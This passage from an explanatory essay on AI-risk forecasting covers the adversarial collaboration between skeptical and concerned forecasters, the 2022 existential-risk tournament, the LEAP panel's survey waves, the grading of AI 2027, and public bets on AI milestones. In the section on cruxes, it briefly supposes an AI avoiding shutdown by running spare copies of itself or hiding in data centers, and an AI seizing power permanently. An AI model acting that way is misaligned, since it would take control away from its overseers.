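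As with much of the partisan gap, people most likely believe what they say about AI risk. Bets change worldviews slowly, because one outcome is weak evidence about how to reason in general. If one camp kept winning bets on many different AI questions, the other would have some reason to trust the winners' judgment about 2100, though Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much.

### How far to trust the results

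Each camp had 11 people, so a few unusual participants could change the ranking of questions. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the participants. A few questions, such as the one about alignment researchers, stayed near the top for the concerned camp. In the skeptical camp's ranking, most of the order below the top few questions was noise, so a lower-ranked question may well be as good as one above it.

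How the institute recruited participants is a more serious limitation. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a long interest in AI risk, funded the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. The institute chose both camps because they disagreed and because it expected them to cooperate. The gap between 20% and 0.12% therefore partly reflects this selection and doesn't show how far apart AI forecasters are in general. People who refuse to cooperate with the other side would presumably have changed their forecasts even less.

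The definitions are also open to dispute. In this project, a collapse counted as existential catastrophe only if the world's population stayed below 1 million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI that seized power permanently but left billions of people alive wouldn't count. One concerned participant, who hadn't become much more optimistic, lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% partly because such a takeover had come to seem more likely.

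The best shared crux is ambiguous in a similar way. An AI might "avoid being shut down" by paying several cloud companies to run spare copies of it, or by the much harder feat of breaking into well-guarded data centers and hiding there. Two people could bet with different feats in mind, and the loser could fairly say that the winner's version was not the one people feared.

Participants may also not know how they would react. Rosenberg and colleagues asked twice about a pair of AI disasters of increasing size, giving participants ten minutes to answer the first time and about an hour the second. Concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37% with the shorter time and 17% with the longer. They first expected the disasters to raise their forecasts, then to lower them slightly, perhaps because they had thought more about how governments would respond.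 They also expected new AI policies to barely change their forecasts, yet several lowered them during the project when politicians started paying attention.

Better cruxes may exist, since participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, but only 33 became quick questions and only four got an hour's thought. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask how people would respond if several events happened together. Ten unrelated questions that each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement would remove about 40% in total. Real questions about AI are related, so the total would be lower, but it could still be several times the reduction from one question.

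Two bettors can also choose a question that suits them, even if it wouldn't suit the typical pair. Riley, a concerned participant, gave METR's finding a 55% chance, and Flint, a skeptical one, gave it 1%. The same crux would remove about 23% of their disagreement. Almost all of this would come from Riley, whose forecast of catastrophe would fall from 30% to 24% if METR found nothing by the end of 2030. Flint's would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3% if METR made the finding by then.

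## What forecasters did when AI outcomes arrived

The adversarial collaboration between skeptical and concerned forecasters recorded how they expected to react to news about AI. The remaining question is how people actually react, and the best evidence comes from forecasters who made numerical predictions and later learned the outcomes.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They forecast dozens of near-term events and the chance of disaster by 2100. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they worked through four stages, and the institute rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that made others' predictions more accurate.

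Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted what other participants would say, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds over the four months, although they could earn money by persuading others.

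The bonuses may have given people too little reason to change their minds. People could earn more by persuading someone else, but accepting a good argument raised their pay only if it improved their score on a question that would resolve soon. Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. One recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

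The forecasters who were most and least worried about AI disagreed about extinction risk but agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so they would have struggled to find near-term bets to make with each other.

The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when it asked for odds of "1 in X" than when it asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less affected by wording, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Still, if wording can change an ordinary person's estimate that much, a small change in that estimate means very little.

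### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

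| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
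| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

If a typical expert and a typical superforecaster had bet on the Olympiad result in 2022 at odds that implied a 5% chance, the expert would have risked $5 to win $95, and both would have expected to gain. The expert would have won, despite thinking the result very unlikely.

The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

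Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

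### Letting the better forecaster's view of risk prevail

Some supporters of betting hope that the side with the better forecasting record will earn trust in its views on catastrophe. To test whether accuracy goes with a particular view of the risk, the institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero.

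Skill at short-run forecasting could still be relevant to judging long-run danger. With only 38 questions, luck affects the ranking and can hide a real correlation. The questions also covered several subjects, and someone who understands AI may know little about hydrogen.

Judging people on the AI results alone would favor the experts. The four results aren't independent, since anyone who expected slow progress was likely to be wrong about all of them. If they count as roughly one result, an observer who trusted both groups equally in 2022 would now trust the experts about 2.5 times as much as the superforecasters. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios in the table would give a figure of about 65 times.

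The observer would then have to apply that trust to forecasts of extinction. If the observer trusts both groups equally, the average of their forecasts, 1% and 6%, is 3.5%. Trusting the 6% group 2.5 times as much gives 4.6%, and trusting it 65 times as much gives 5.9%. The two weighted averages assume that a group that was less wrong about test scores is more likely to be right about extinction, which the institute's data don't support.

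The choice of questions would largely decide which side won, since questions about AI benchmarks favor the experts and questions about climate technology favor the superforecasters. The institute is also studying whether people who are good at predicting other participants' answers make more reliable long-range forecasts. Those people gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk, so judging forecasters by that skill would favor the less worried side. Each side would have good reason to contest the questions before agreeing to accept the result.

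Short-run questions may also favor forecasters who assume that little will change, because many of the 38 were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. That assumption is useless for judging whether an unprecedented catastrophe will happen by 2100, and it failed on AI, the subject in dispute.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute plans to check whether accuracy over five to eight years is related to views on existential risk.

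### A panel that forecasts every month

The tournament asked people for forecasts over a few months in 2022. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, surveys the same people about once a month, so it can show how their views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts and the superforecasters each include people from both the concerned and skeptical camps.

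LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000 and members of the public $8 a survey. The institute adds prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that, like the quadratic rule, reward people for stating what they believe. Participants can't lose their own money.

In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took both surveys.

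| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The public hardly moved, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81, and its gap with the superforecasters doubled. The institute gives one figure for the whole public, which doesn't show whether Democrats and Republicans moved together.

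The convergence is encouraging because the superforecasters, who had been further off about AI, revised their views more. But the averages don't show how much individual answers moved in both directions. Among the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

AI had been beating the panel's forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though the test had only 15 problems, so this meant solving 5. The median expert had also given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That happened 14 years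 early, in November 2026, with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge that Landymore describes.

It is harder to say what caused the revision. Accuracy prizes can't have had much to do with it, because nobody can check a forecast about 2040 yet. LEAP also has no unpaid group for comparison. The institute publishes its survey results, so superforecasters could have moved toward the experts after reading the experts' forecasts.

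LEAP also settles some questions by asking its own panel later, which can make the answers hard to interpret. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that LEAP had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose it should answer 30%, whether they are 99% sure or 51% sure. The institute changed its wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now gives the 23% as a share of panelists.

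### Impact and danger

The superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact the most, but they could have done so without becoming more worried, because a technology can have an enormous impact without being dangerous. In the spring 2026 survey, 70% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered AI risk. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, once assuming slow AI progress until 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

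| Catastrophe caused by AI before the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These answers suggest that an expert who goes from being certain AI progress will be slow to being certain it will be rapid should add 8 percentage points to their estimate of the risk by 2100. An expert who shifts 10 points of probability from slow to rapid should therefore add roughly 0.8 points. The revisions between 2025 and 2026 were modest, so they probably imply only a small change in expected risk.

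The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the next wave, in which the median expert also expected large benefits: about 1.1 million fewer deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid than if it is slow. That wave didn't repeat the questions about risk, so the ninth wave is a first measurement of the panel's views on danger and can't show whether events have changed them.

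The forecasts show where bets on AI accidents might be possible. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters had been less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, but they gave a serious accident a slightly higher chance, so typical members of the two groups would want the same side of a bet. Both groups put about a quarter of their probability before the end of 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% to 18% by then.

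In the same wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order resembled such a restriction but didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

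### People who had gone on record

Like skeptics, some forecasters who worry about AI misjudged the pace. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group concludes that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace it had forecast, while most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule.

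The group graded its own predictions, but it doesn't seem to have been lenient. Averaging the 15 predictions would have given 75%, but the group preferred 65% because seven of them concerned computing power, which it considers less informative than what AI can do. It had expected a score of 85% on a software test by mid-2025, but the best model at that time reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the forecast, reaching a rate of about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

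The AI Futures Project moved its expected dates for powerful AI later during 2025, while LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The first group had expected too much and the second too little, and both corrected themselves without needing a bet. But the AI Futures Project's grading doesn't include a new probability of catastrophe.

In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours by May 8. *AI 2027* implied about 120 hours, or three working weeks. The truth may well lie between the two forecasts. METR reported in November that the length of tasks AI completes half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% figure grew as fast from May, it would be about 12 hours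 by December.

Individual forecasters have also publicly changed their minds about what AI can do. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) concluded that they were now close, citing AI's success with open mathematical problems and its high places in forecasting contests. He works with an AI forecasting company, which gives him a reason to be enthusiastic, but the contest results are public.

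Public bets that have already been decided are rarer. The bet between Marcus and Brundage runs to the end of 2027. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought powerful AI was further away than many people believed, offered an even-odds bet on seven milestones. According to Manifold, they would win if no more than one had been reached by January 1, 2026. The milestones included a score above 90% on MATH, a gold medal at the Olympiad, a robot that washes and puts away dishes as fast as a person, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

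The forecasters who bet on slower AI progress lost after AI models reached two milestones, passing 90% on MATH and then achieving the Olympiad result of July 2025. Before the bet closed, one of them had written on Manifold that they would very probably lose. He said that his AI timelines had been "simply too long" and that he hadn't noticed the milestones would be reached if past trends merely continued. Overlooking those trends was a mistake in designing the bet, but he didn't use it to excuse his timelines. He had changed his mind about how fast AI would improve, but his comment didn't mention danger.

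In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his economics midterms, Bryan Caplan bet Barnett that no AI would get A's on most of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 earned an A about two months later, and Caplan admitted he was surprised. He still made his second bet on the world's survival, but its terms would have suited him whether he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 1% or 20%, so it doesn't show whether he had become more worried.
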